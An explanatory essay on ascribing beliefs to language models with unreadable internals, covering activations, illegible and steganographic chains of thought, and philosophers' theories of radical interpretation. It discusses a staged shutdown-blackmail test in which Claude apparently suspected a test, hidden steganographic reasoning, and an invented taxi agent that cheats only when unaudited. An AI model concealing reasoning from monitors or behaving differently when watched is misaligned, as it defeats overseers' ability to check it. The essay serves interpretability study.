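# Attributing beliefs to AI systems whose internal codes humans cannot yet read

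## What it means to ascribe a belief to a system whose code cannot be read

To ascribe a belief to an artificial intelligence system is to claim that the system takes something to be true, such as that Paris is in France or that the person typing is a child. Researchers make such claims about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also make claims about a model's goals and its unwritten reasoning. When the subject is a person, claims like these rest on what the person says and does. A language model also produces text, but it computes with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and the reasoning it writes out is sometimes gibberish or might mean something other than what it appears to mean. Decades before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about what would justify ascribing a belief to an unfamiliar system.

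### From text to numbers and back

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" as an example. The software puts a standing instruction in front of the question, cuts the combined text into 29 tokens (words or parts of words) and swaps each token for an index number. Each index number is then replaced with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token's meaning. These lists pass through the layers of the network, and each layer computes new lists from the old ones. The network then returns a set of probabilities in which "Charles" should rank high, with "The" as another plausible opening. The software picks a token,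 adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a special token that ends the response.

The lists of numbers in the middle are the model's activations. Each activation is the list that the model computes at one layer and one position in the text. According to the lecture notes *Transformers*, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers and computes 12,288 numbers for each position at each layer. Counting one list per layer, such a model computes about 34 million numbers for a text of 29 tokens. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print every one of them, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers have nothing like this access to a human brain. But they lack a dictionary for translating the model's numbers into what they mean.

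Activations are easy to confuse with weights. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next, while activations depend on the text the model is processing. What a model learns from a prompt exists only in the context and the activations, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and it is gone when the conversation ends.

Many models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One school problem in the same textbook asks how much birdseed Herman needs for December, January and February at half a cup each morning and half a cup each afternoon. The worked answer adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, combines the two half cups into one cup a day, and arrives at 90 cups. Users once drew out such working by putting examples of it in the prompt, but developers now train models to produce it by default. Since every token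 the model writes becomes input for the next, the model can use the chain of thought to do part of its computation, as a person uses scratch paper. The chain of thought is written in ordinary sentences, but Chalmers has two reservations about using it to find out what a model is doing. It often misstates the reasons for an answer, and it probably leaves out much of what goes on in the activations.

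### Three kinds of opaque encoding

An opaque encoding is any internal state or output that may carry content but that people cannot yet read. This includes strings of random-looking words, which could be a private shorthand or could mean nothing. Activations are the most common case, since every language model computes them whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

Another case is illegible written reasoning, where the chain of thought is visible but a reader can't follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a usable definition of legibility, which is whether a typical, unaided human can follow the reasoning, even if the reasoning is bad. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A chain of thought in a different language from the user's prompt could therefore score zero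 for legibility and full marks for coverage, though a translator could easily make it readable.

Other examples look harder to decode. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that three models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their working and then give a perfectly coherent final answer. Claude models were more legible. Some of this illegibility may come from how a company hosts the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a later rerun of the R1 experiments through a different provider, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, compared with 29.4% above 7 in the original experiments. Hosting doesn't offer an explanation for every case. A LessWrong discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* cites a line from the working of OpenAI's model o3: "disclaim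 disclaim synergy customizing illusions." The contributor who cites it doubts that this is an efficient private language, because it repeats the same word twice in a row, and suspects that o3's style drifted because nothing in training held it to normal English.

Steganographic text looks ordinary but carries a second, concealed content. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, contrast steganography with cryptography. Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. Their example is a tweet praising a political leader that conceals a harsh attack on the same leader.

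*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes hidden messages from hidden reasoning. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has in innocent-looking text. In steganographic reasoning, it works through one topic in text that appears to be about another, so the concealed content contributes to the computation. As of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. The paper also distinguishes both from unfaithful chain of thought, in which the displayed reasoning is readable but doesn't match the real reasoning. That is a failure of honesty or self-description and doesn't involve a code.

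### What kind of thing a belief is

Philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, whatever words express it, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of a propositional attitude report as "S A that P": a subject, an attitude and a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life." Someone else might doubt or fear the same proposition.

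Belief differs from related mental states mostly in the role it plays. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to act as though it is and to use that claim as a premise in other reasoning. Someone who wants it to rain will act differently. Someone who merely supposes that it is raining, to work out whether the match would go ahead, need not reach for an umbrella.

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Betting is the usual way to give the number a meaning. If you think a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, your credence that it is open is 0.75, and you should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. But people don't always believe the claims in which they have the highest credence. Someone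 with a ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that they will lose and still regard the matter as open, while fully believing, with a lower credence, that their son is at school.

A belief can also be active ("occurrent", as philosophers say) or stored ("dispositional" or "standing"). Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but he seldom has the thought. His belief is active when it crosses his mind and stored the rest of the time. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks: active attitudes would be in the activations, and stored ones in the weights. So a researcher who inspects the activations while a model writes a recipe, and finds no trace of the belief that Paris is the capital of France, has learned nothing about whether the model has that belief. Not every stored belief will have its own entry, either. Most people believe that there are fewer than 9 planets,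 fewer than 10, and fewer than 11, but it seems unlikely that anyone keeps a separate record for each.

### Which concept, which proposition, which attitude

Suppose researchers examine a model's activations and establish that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. Chalmers uses this case to show that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to tell whether the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The order of the concepts also matters, since a history book in which humans kill wolves uses the same concepts as one in which wolves kill humans.

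Even if researchers recover a whole proposition, for instance that a war has broken out, they still don't know what role it plays in the model. It could be a belief about the state of the world, a goal, or a supposition adopted because a user asked for a short story. The proposition is the same in each case, but the implications for safety are very different.

A full reading therefore has to identify, in turn, which concept is active, which proposition it belongs to, and which attitude the system has towards that proposition. Chalmers sketches such a reading for a chess program, in which each line names an attitude as well as a claim. It starts with "Goal: I win this game of chess", followed by a judgement, at credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move.

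Current methods do best on the first question, but even there the answers can be uncertain. In 2024 Anthropic broke down the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into about 34 million components, of which around 100 were active at a time. One responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively, which is decent evidence of a concept. Another component was active when the model flattered its user, and the researchers labelled it "sycophancy". But one can flatter without having the concept of flattery, as Chalmers notes, so this component may mark a habit of the model's without representing anything.

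### Under-reading and over-reading

An interpreter can under-read a system by failing to ascribe a belief, goal or line of reasoning that it has, or over-read it by ascribing one that it doesn't have. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a likely example of each. The company trained a verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, and applied it to a staged test in which Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In some runs Claude declined, and wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test. The verbalizer's description of Claude's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If that description is right, anyone who had relied on the transcript alone would have under-read the model. But the verbalizer's descriptions can also be false. One said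 that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in it. Anthropic could catch that mistake by checking the text, but a falsely ascribed belief would be much harder to detect.

An interpreter who mistakes a supposition for a goal makes two errors at once, ascribing a goal the system doesn't have and missing the supposition it does have. This is the most common risk when interpreting a model at the level of concepts, because the concept of poison is presumably active in a model that is refusing to help with a poisoning as well as in one that is helping.

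### Three views and where they part

Both definitions assume, problematically, that there is a fact about what the system believes. In the 1970s, philosophers posed a basic form of the problem, called radical interpretation, which is the task of working out what a system believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of the three. Donald Davidson, who introduced the name in 1973, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, together with a principle of charity that prefers readings on which the subject is largely right or rational. David Lewis replied in 1974 with an imaginary subject called Karl and let the interpreter use every physical fact about him, including facts about the inside of his head. Chalmers adds a version for computers, in which the interpreter starts from the program, its weights and activations, its inputs and outputs, and relevant facts about its surroundings.

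Three views of belief in AI systems have grown out of this and neighbouring debates.

- To believe something is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in a pattern that ascribing the belief captures, whatever the machinery inside. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this superficialism.
- To believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and that plays the part of a belief in producing behaviour, a position known as representationalism.
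- We should withhold the ascription, either because beliefs are a mistaken posit of everyday psychology, or because AI systems lack something that belief requires, such as consciousness or understanding, or because the evidence is not yet in.

Researchers disagree about what shows that a belief attribution is correct. On the behavioural view, an attribution is justified if it predicts what the system will do and say, especially in situations that were not used to arrive at it. Researchers who study the system's internals also ask whether some internal state varies with the fact it supposedly represents, which they often test with a probe (a small classifier trained on activations), and whether changing that state changes the behaviour to match. A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still doubt that the system has beliefs, because a thermostat also has a state that varies with the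 temperature and controls the heating, and few people would say it has beliefs.

The blackmail test raises a different dispute, about whether a translated state is a belief. The verbalizer's sentence gives a proposition, that the scenario is a set-up, but not Claude's attitude toward it. Claude might have been convinced of it or might have been weighing it as one possibility among several. Someone who holds the behavioural view will want to know whether Claude acts differently in scenarios it has better reason to think are real.

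People disagree about unreadable text less because of their philosophy than because they expect to find different things in it. The o3 line could be a step in a calculation, a leftover habit with no function, or noise, and its strangeness doesn't favor any of these explanations. The principle of charity gives an interpreter some reason to look for sense in the line. But the principle was meant for interpreting speakers, and part of the question is whether there is a speaker behind "disclaim disclaim".

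People also disagree about which errors are worse. Someone who mainly fears a capable system with a concealed plan will accept many false alarms to avoid missing the real one. Someone who thinks that talk of machine beliefs is a category mistake will count every false alarm as harm, both to the engineers who investigate it and to a public that already finds it easy to see a mind in a chatbot. The two can agree on every number in an activation and still disagree about whether to write that the model believes anything.

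## The view that beliefs are read from behaviour

People ascribe beliefs to one another without inspecting a brain. When a colleague arrives for a meeting at three, we say she believed it was at three, and if she had arrived at four without an apology, we would say she believed it was at four. On the behavioural view, believing that the meeting is at three consists in acting, and being ready to act, in the ways that the belief would make sensible. Anyone who knew how she would behave in every situation would therefore know everything about what she believes, and neuroscience could add nothing further.

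The view suits language models well. An interpreter can apply it without reading the model's activations, and a researcher who finds a suggestive pattern in them still has to observe the model's behaviour before calling the pattern a belief rather than a supposition. Researchers can also test how a model would have behaved if its prompt had been different. They can restart it from exactly the same point a thousand times, change one sentence of the prompt, and observe what it does, whereas we can only guess what the colleague would have done if the invitation had said four.

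The same behaviour fits many different sets of beliefs, so the philosophers who developed the view spent much of their effort working out what could narrow them down.

### Translating from nothing

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine posed the problem in 1960 with a thought experiment he called radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives a version in which a translator in the Amazon meets a speaker of a language she knows nothing about. A rabbit runs past, he says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. Suppose she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points to another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", and he answers "Evet". She points to an owl and asks again, and he answers "York". After enough such tests, she can conclude that the two sentences have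 the same stimulus meaning, that is, whatever prompts him to accept or reject "Gavagai" prompts her to accept or reject "Lo, a rabbit".

A second translator wonders whether these people think of the world as made up of parts rather than whole objects, so he translates "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every "yes" or "no" that supports the first translator's version supports his equally well. A third might prefer "a rabbit time-slice", a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The first translator might try to settle the matter by pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she would first need to translate "same", and her rival can keep his version by translating that word as "belongs with".

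Quine concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, not merely that translators can never be sure of it. The facts about when the speaker would assent and dissent do not fix the word's reference in the way that the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature, and Quine held that no other facts could bear on the question. Someone who thinks that facts about the speaker's brain are also relevant can agree that assent and dissent do not settle the reference, and object only that Quine gave the translators too little evidence.

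The translators' disagreement is a smaller problem for attributing beliefs than it first appears. They break the speaker's belief down differently, but they make nearly the same predictions about what he will do because of it. For example, both expect him to set a snare if he is hungry.

### The circle of belief and meaning

The second translator based his translation on an assumption about what the speakers believe. Quine's student Donald Davidson made this connection central to the problem. His interpreter starts with evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, and in which circumstances. But a person holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. Davidson calls the attitude a "vector" of the two, as Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*. If the man in the forest hasn't noticed the rabbit, "Gavagai" may have nothing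 to do with rabbits. The interpreter needs to know what the man believes to work out what he means, and vice versa.

In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas quote Davidson's solution, which is to find "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". The method is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker agrees with her about what is plainly going on around them, and uses that assumption to work out what his sentences mean. Because no two people agree about everything, this will at some point make him look irrational. She then attributes a mistaken belief to him, and Davidson holds that error "is what gives belief its point".

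The interpreter builds a theory that states, for every sentence in the language, when it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss", which is true if and only if snow is white. Since snow is white and grass is green, the sentence is also true if and only if grass is green, so a theory could give the wrong reading and still be correct about when the sentence is true. Davidson answers that the theory has to build the truth conditions of whole sentences out of their words. An interpreter who takes "Schnee" to mean grass will have trouble explaining why a German points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". The theory must also hold in cases that never arose. If snow were not white and grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false. A wrong reading of one word therefore causes errors in sentences across the language,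 which gives the interpreter far more to check against than any one sentence could.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, holds that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity in our language is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He thinks this claim needs an argument, because merely asserting it makes translatability the test of a language. He finds some support in the fact that speaking requires many finely discriminated beliefs and intentions, which we seem unable to ascribe to a speaker whose words we can't translate. This gives a reason to doubt that an illegible chain of thought is language at all if no interpreter could ever read it, but the reason doesn't apply to text that nobody has read so far.

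The same paper has an example that also applies to verbalizers, the models that describe other models' activations. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but that we can't understand Plutonian ourselves. He points out that we would have only the Saturnian's word that it was translating, and only if we had understood the Saturnian correctly. Likewise, a verbalizer's fluent English is no evidence that it is translating anything.

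Ellis raises a more basic objection. Davidson's arguments assume that minds are open to interpretation, so that a fully informed interpreter could find out everything a speaker believes. Davidson supports this assumption by appealing to what interpreters do, but their practice bears on the nature of belief only if the assumption is already true. Ellis concludes that Davidson has given no reason to reject the view that a belief could be private, even in principle, but doesn't say that Davidson is wrong.

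### Solving for Karl

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) widened the evidence to every physical fact about an imaginary subject, Karl. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. The interpreter knows nothing about Karl's mind or language and must "solve for the rest": his beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same attitudes as he would express them, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis uses this interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts settle the mental ones, not to propose a research project.

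He lists six constraints on a solution, which he takes from what everybody tacitly knows about people:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, perhaps allowing for the life he has led.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In the exact version, his action has the highest expected utility of those open to him, meaning the best average result when he weights each outcome by how likely he thinks it.
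- Truthfulness: his attitudes to talk are those of someone in a community where people try to say "Ionlay!" only when there is a lion.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: he is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.
- The triangle: his attitudes come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

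Lewis thinks Davidson relies too heavily at the start on which sentences Karl accepts. Lewis would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, treating speech as just one part of it, and only then assign meanings to his words. This order is harder to follow with a chatbot, which does little except produce text, so its interpreter tends to be pushed towards Davidson's starting point. An agent that books flights and edits files gives the interpreter other behaviour to compare with what it says.

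Lewis tolerates some indeterminacy. A compulsive thief's desires, for example, may be so confused that several imperfect readings fit equally well, and then there is no fact about which is right. But he refuses to accept that two different readings of Karl's attitudes could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He declares as an article of faith ("Credo") that a proof that they could would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

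### A taxi takes the long road

Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour. In an invented case, a software agent drives a taxi from a station to a hospital. The short road takes 10 minutes when it is open and 50 when it is blocked, because the driver has to turn back. The long road always takes 25. The company charges £12 for the short road and £20 for the long one. The agent takes the long road. One observer says it believes the short road is blocked and wants to get there quickly. Another says it believes the short road is open and wants the higher fare.

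Let *p* be the agent's credence that the short road is blocked, and *w* the number of minutes it would give up for an extra pound. Counting everything in minutes, the short road is worth 12*w* − (10 + 40*p*) to the agent and the long road is worth 20*w* − 25. The long road therefore comes out ahead whenever

8*w* + 40*p* > 15.

An agent that doesn't care about money (*w* = 0) will take the long road if its credence in a blockage is above 0.375. An agent certain that the road is open (*p* = 0) will take it if a pound is worth more than 1.875 minutes. Countless combinations in between also satisfy the inequality, including a credence of 0.2 with a pound worth one minute. The observers' evidence rules out the combinations on one side of a line but can't distinguish among the rest.

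Two further tests work much better. In one, the observers show the agent live footage of the short road, empty and open, which should bring *p* close to 0. In the other, the company pays the same fare for both routes, which removes *w* from the comparison, so the agent's choice depends on its credence.

| Shown that the road is open | Paid the same fare on both roads | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
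| Takes the short road | Takes the long road | It believed the road was blocked and wanted speed |
| Takes the long road | Takes the short road | It believed the road was open and wanted the fare |
| Takes the short road | Takes the short road | It had some of each motive, and neither was enough alone |
| Takes the long road | Takes the long road | Each motive was enough alone, or it distrusts the camera, or it wants something else |

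The last row requires another test, in which the agent both sees the footage and gets equal fares. An agent that had both motives will now take the short road, while one that thinks the footage is a week old will not.

An observer can also adjust the translation of an agent's codes to fit the beliefs and desires they ascribe to it. If the agent writes "B7" in its log on every long trip, the code might mean "road blocked" or "better fare", and an observer who thinks the agent is greedy will naturally prefer "better fare". A log entry made when the road is visibly blocked and the fares are equal would help, because only "road blocked" would make that entry true.

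These tests work by changing what the agent knows or what it stands to gain, and seeing what it does next. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that this feature is essential to Lewis's mature theory and that readers of the 1974 paper often miss it. A system of beliefs and desires can be written as a pair ⟨*P*, *U*⟩, where *P* gives a probability to each way the world might be and *U* measures how desirable each would be. An internal state counts as that pair only if, for any evidence *e*, receiving *e* turns it into a state that counts as ⟨*P*(· | *e*), *U*⟩, with the probabilities updated on *e* and the desires unchanged. The new state must also produce the behaviour with the highest expected utility under the updated pair. Elliott's example is a fear of clowns, which may consist partly in a readiness to run from red noses and silly shoes even if no circus ever comes to town.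 What Karl has actually seen and done is only a small part of the evidence about him.

### Which kind of charity

No number of tests can rule out every absurd interpretation. An observer can always say that the taxi agent believes every camera feed is fake, or that its only basic desire is to pass the gasworks on the long road. Some rule has to count against such interpretations, and philosophers have proposed several, known as principles of charity.

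The simplest rule tells the interpreter to make as many of the subject's beliefs true as possible, with the interpreter as judge. "As many as possible" has no clear meaning, because even a person's beliefs about the number of planets can be multiplied without end. The rule also fails in ordinary cases. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy described a guest, Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher in the garden, whom Paul hasn't seen. An interpreter who maximises truth will say that Paul is talking, correctly, about the man in the garden, but everyone else will say that he has made a natural mistake about the man with the glass.

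Another form of charity is to attribute coherent beliefs, which are consistent and lead to one another by decent reasoning. Interpreters can hardly do without some coherence, because a reading on which the taxi agent believes that the road is both open and blocked predicts nothing. But coherence is easy to achieve without truth, as in a well-constructed novel or a conspiracy theory.

Grandy's own proposal, the principle of humanity, is that the interpreter should prefer the reading on which the subject's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as ours are, so that we can understand the subject's errors. Lewis makes a similar move in his 1974 paper. He first states a crude principle, on which Karl simply shares our beliefs, then suggests that it would be more charitable to ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. In the improved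 version, some common method of learning from experience would produce roughly our beliefs from our history and roughly Karl's from his.

The choice of principle matters for language models. A model whose training text ends before an election may name the defeated candidate as the country's president. An interpreter who maximises truth is under pressure to find some sense in which that answer is correct. Coherence doesn't settle the question, since either candidate's being president would fit with many other beliefs the model might hold. On the humane reading, the model believes what a person would believe after reading the same text and nothing since. This reading predicts that the model will change its answer when shown a newspaper from after the election, which a researcher can test.

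Colin McGinn argued in 1977 that ascribing beliefs doesn't require charity in Davidson's sense. Davidson needs to fix what a speaker believes in order to work out what the speaker's words mean, but assuming that the speaker is right is only one way to do this. An interpreter could instead assume that the speaker is wrong about certain things and work out the meaning from there. An interpreter who can trace what the subject perceives can also identify what a belief is about without a background of true beliefs. Someone who thinks that the stars are holes in a dark dome may be wrong about nearly everything to do with stars, but we can still tell that his beliefs are about the stars because he is looking at them.

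Davidson would answer that the stargazer must share many beliefs with us (that holes let light through, that the sky is above him) before we can say he has a belief about stars. That seems right, but it concedes the argument about truth, because shared background of this kind makes a mistake intelligible and nobody has shown that it must amount to a majority of true beliefs. McGinn's objection is much stronger against maximising truth than against the principle of humanity. An interpreter can work out what the taxi agent's faulty camera shows it, then ascribe the belief that a reasonable system would form from that picture. She is assuming that the agent's belief makes sense, not that it is true.

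### Patterns or inner states

Daniel Dennett argues that if a reading passes every test, there is nothing more to having the belief. He developed this view in papers from 1971 and in the book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. You could calculate the path of every electron, which is hopeless. You could study the program and work out what it is designed to do. Or you could assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, work out the best move, and predict that one. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance. He counts any system as a believer if the method reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

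Critics have often objected that this view makes belief depend on the observer. Dennett replies that the patterns in behaviour are real. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. Without the idea of belief, they would never notice that a stockbroker could have placed the same order by phone, by letter or with a nod, with the same effect on the market. He allows that you can say the thermostat believes the room is cold, but you gain nothing over knowing how it works. The more a system can do, the more you can learn from the intentional stance that you could not easily have learned otherwise. He also accepts that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own rate of error, and that no further fact would decide between them.

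Many philosophers also attribute this view to Lewis. Elliott argues that they are mistaken, and that the mistake comes largely from the 1974 paper. Lewis later called that paper too behaviouristic. In his considered view, beliefs are inner physical states that cause behaviour, and we identify them using everyday psychology's description of what they typically do. The principles of interpretation summarise that description, but they do not themselves make it true that Karl believes anything. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker likewise calls Lewis's strategy internalist, and the most developed strategy of that kind he knows of.

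Lewis's view differs from pure behaviourism in unusual cases. His 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* describes a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator, that state does not play its usual role. Lewis says that the defective machine still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because that is what the state is in calculators of its kind. Similarly, and contrary to pure behaviourism, Karl might believe that he is a fool although nothing in his own behaviour calls for it, because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people.

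Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to, and that Karl's beliefs are indeterminate to the extent that they depend on his kind. This problem rarely comes up with people, but a language model might belong with every copy running the same weights, with every model from the same developer, or only with the conversations in which it plays a particular character. If a company retrains a model and one internal state starts to function differently, Lewis's theory does not settle whether the state has changed its meaning or become defective.

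Elliott corrects several other misreadings of Lewis, two of which affect how strong the behavioural case looks. One is that Lewis wanted the interpreter to make Karl as rational as possible, when he wanted Karl to come out about as rational as people ordinarily are and warned against over-rationalising. The other is Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's argument that Lewis's theory depends on a theorem in decision theory, which shows that one can deduce an agent's degrees of belief and desire from its preferences if those preferences satisfy certain strict conditions. Real agents don't satisfy the conditions, so on their view the theory fails. Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to extract beliefs from preferences alone, but also relied on evidence and the presumption of reasonable starting beliefs. The taxi case supports Elliott's reply, because one choice left a region of possible readings and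 showing the agent new evidence shrank it.

### Varying the conversation

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) propose a programme for applying the behavioural approach to language models. They focus on practical questions, such as whether people can trust a model and predict what it will do, and leave aside whether models have mental states in the traditional sense. They think researchers should start with behaviour rather than by looking for beliefs inside the network. They doubt, for instance, that current probes could tell a belief from a working assumption.

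The model for this view comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electrical fields to avoid jamming each other, and researchers had mapped this reflex in detail by applying signals across the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these broad signals corresponded to communication and that prey produced narrow ones. Observing this behaviour led them to try narrow signals, which revealed an internal filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

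For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. They name four things a researcher can vary in it:

- the training and standing instructions behind the model;
- the prompt, which might ask for information, propose a plan or try to talk the model out of its safeguards;
- the tools the model can use, such as a search engine or an email account;
- how much of the earlier conversation it can still see.

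Behaviour includes what the model writes and what it does with its tools. The tests should be severe, an idea taken from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A model would almost certainly fail a severe test if the hypothesis were false. Asking the taxi agent why it took the long road is not a severe test of its honesty, since a greedy agent would also say that the short road was blocked. Paying the same fare for both roads comes much closer to a severe test.

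Their best illustration is a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice to make, such as picking disposable or reusable utensils. The models then debated the question, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about the topic. When the researchers repeated the questions and the choices, the stated views had shifted significantly and the choices had shifted with them. Friedman and Duede rightly observe that one can report all this without saying that the models believe anything, which is a strength if the aim is to warn people about long conversations. On the behavioural view of belief, though, the agreement between what the models said and what they chose is some evidence that a belief changed. The evidence would be stronger if the choices had come up in an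 unrelated task, where a model that was only keeping up its side of a debate would have no reason to stay consistent.

Some researchers doubt that behaviour is the right place to look first. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that ChatGPT has internal representations, but find the evidence unclear on whether these guide its actions as beliefs would. They point out that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' internals. Models produce enormous amounts of text, so the shortage must be one of variety. Most of what they do is talk, whereas people can show that they believe a floor is solid in many ways besides saying so. The shortage eases as models act more through tools. Friedman and Duede accept a drawback of their own view, that a result from one kind of conversation may not carry over to another.

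### Imitators and concealers

If a charitable translation makes sense of what a stranger in the Amazon says, that is good evidence for the translation, because a wrong one would soon have produced nonsense. But a language model's remarks make sense largely because the people who wrote its training text made sense. If the model is asked to speak as a medieval monk and then as a stockbroker, a charitable interpreter will conclude that it sincerely believes what it says in both roles.

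Interpretationists reply by looking at what stays the same in a model's behaviour when it changes character. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther has to book a flight from London to Tokyo, and it chooses a route that is short only on a globe. The role explains what the model says about the earth's shape, while a belief that the earth is round explains the booking. If the model instead booked flat-earth routes as a flat-earther and sensible ones as a stockbroker, then on this view the model itself would have no belief about the earth's shape, though each character might. Interpretationists can accept that conclusion, but someone reading only transcripts could easily miss it.

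Charity about desires is much harder to defend. Lewis's principle is to represent Karl as desiring what he ought to desire, which is a sensible starting point for a human being. But someone who wants to know whether training has given a system a harmful goal cannot start by presuming that it hasn't. Lewis himself applies the principle only approximately, because training can change a person's basic values as well as their particular tastes. A model's training is so unlike a human upbringing that the presumption of shared values should count for very little. The presumption of shared beliefs about everyday facts is better supported, since the model learned those facts from human writing.

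A system that conceals its goals poses a further difficulty. Lewis lets the interpreter take speech at face value unless the subject has a reason to deceive, but she can only tell whether it has one if she knows what it wants. In the method Lewis builds from Davidson's ideas, she starts with a charitable guess, uses it to decide when to trust what Karl says, revises her picture of his desires, and repeats until nothing changes. With a competent deceiver, this method can settle on the wrong answer. The interpreter ascribes no sinister goal in her first guess, so she sees no reason for secrecy and believes the subject's denials, which she then takes as confirming the guess. Lewis's preferred order is safer here because the interpreter treats a denial as one more action to explain, and a greedy taxi agent would deny being greedy.

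Interpretationists can add that deceivers need many true beliefs. A taxi agent can't hide its greed from the company unless it knows which road is open, what the company would object to and when the company is checking. Its behaviour should therefore vary with its beliefs about who is watching. If it takes the short road when it has reason to expect an audit, and the long road on otherwise identical trips, then hidden greed explains the pattern better than honest caution, which doesn't explain it at all. An interpreter who applies charity, in the sense of making the system intelligible, will therefore attribute hidden greed to the agent.

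The reply has a limit, which comes from the distinction Lewis drew at the start. Suppose the agent overcharges only on 29 February. It has that disposition every day of the year, so an interpreter who knew all its dispositions would know about it, and the behavioural account of what the agent wants could be correct. But a company that tested the agent thoroughly from March to January would find nothing wrong.

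## The view that beliefs are internal states to be located

Something inside the taxi agent makes it overcharge on 29 February, and it is there every other day of the year too. Representationalists think that beliefs and goals are internal states of this kind. On their view, believing that the short road is blocked means having a state that both represents the road as blocked and steers the agent around it. A stored photograph of a "road closed" sign represents a blockage, but if the agent's route planner never opens the file, the agent doesn't believe that the road is blocked. If representationalists are right, an engineer with the right method could inspect the agent in March and find its plan to overcharge on 29 February, without having thought to test that date.

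### The case for looking inside

Because models offer thin behaviour and open internals, Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it is easier to find out whether they have beliefs on this view than on the behavioural one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that the usual ways of getting a person to reveal a belief don't work on a model. To learn your credence that it will rain, a researcher can ask you to announce a number *x*, then pay you 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If your real credence is *c*, you can expect to receive

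1 − *c*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *c*)*x*²

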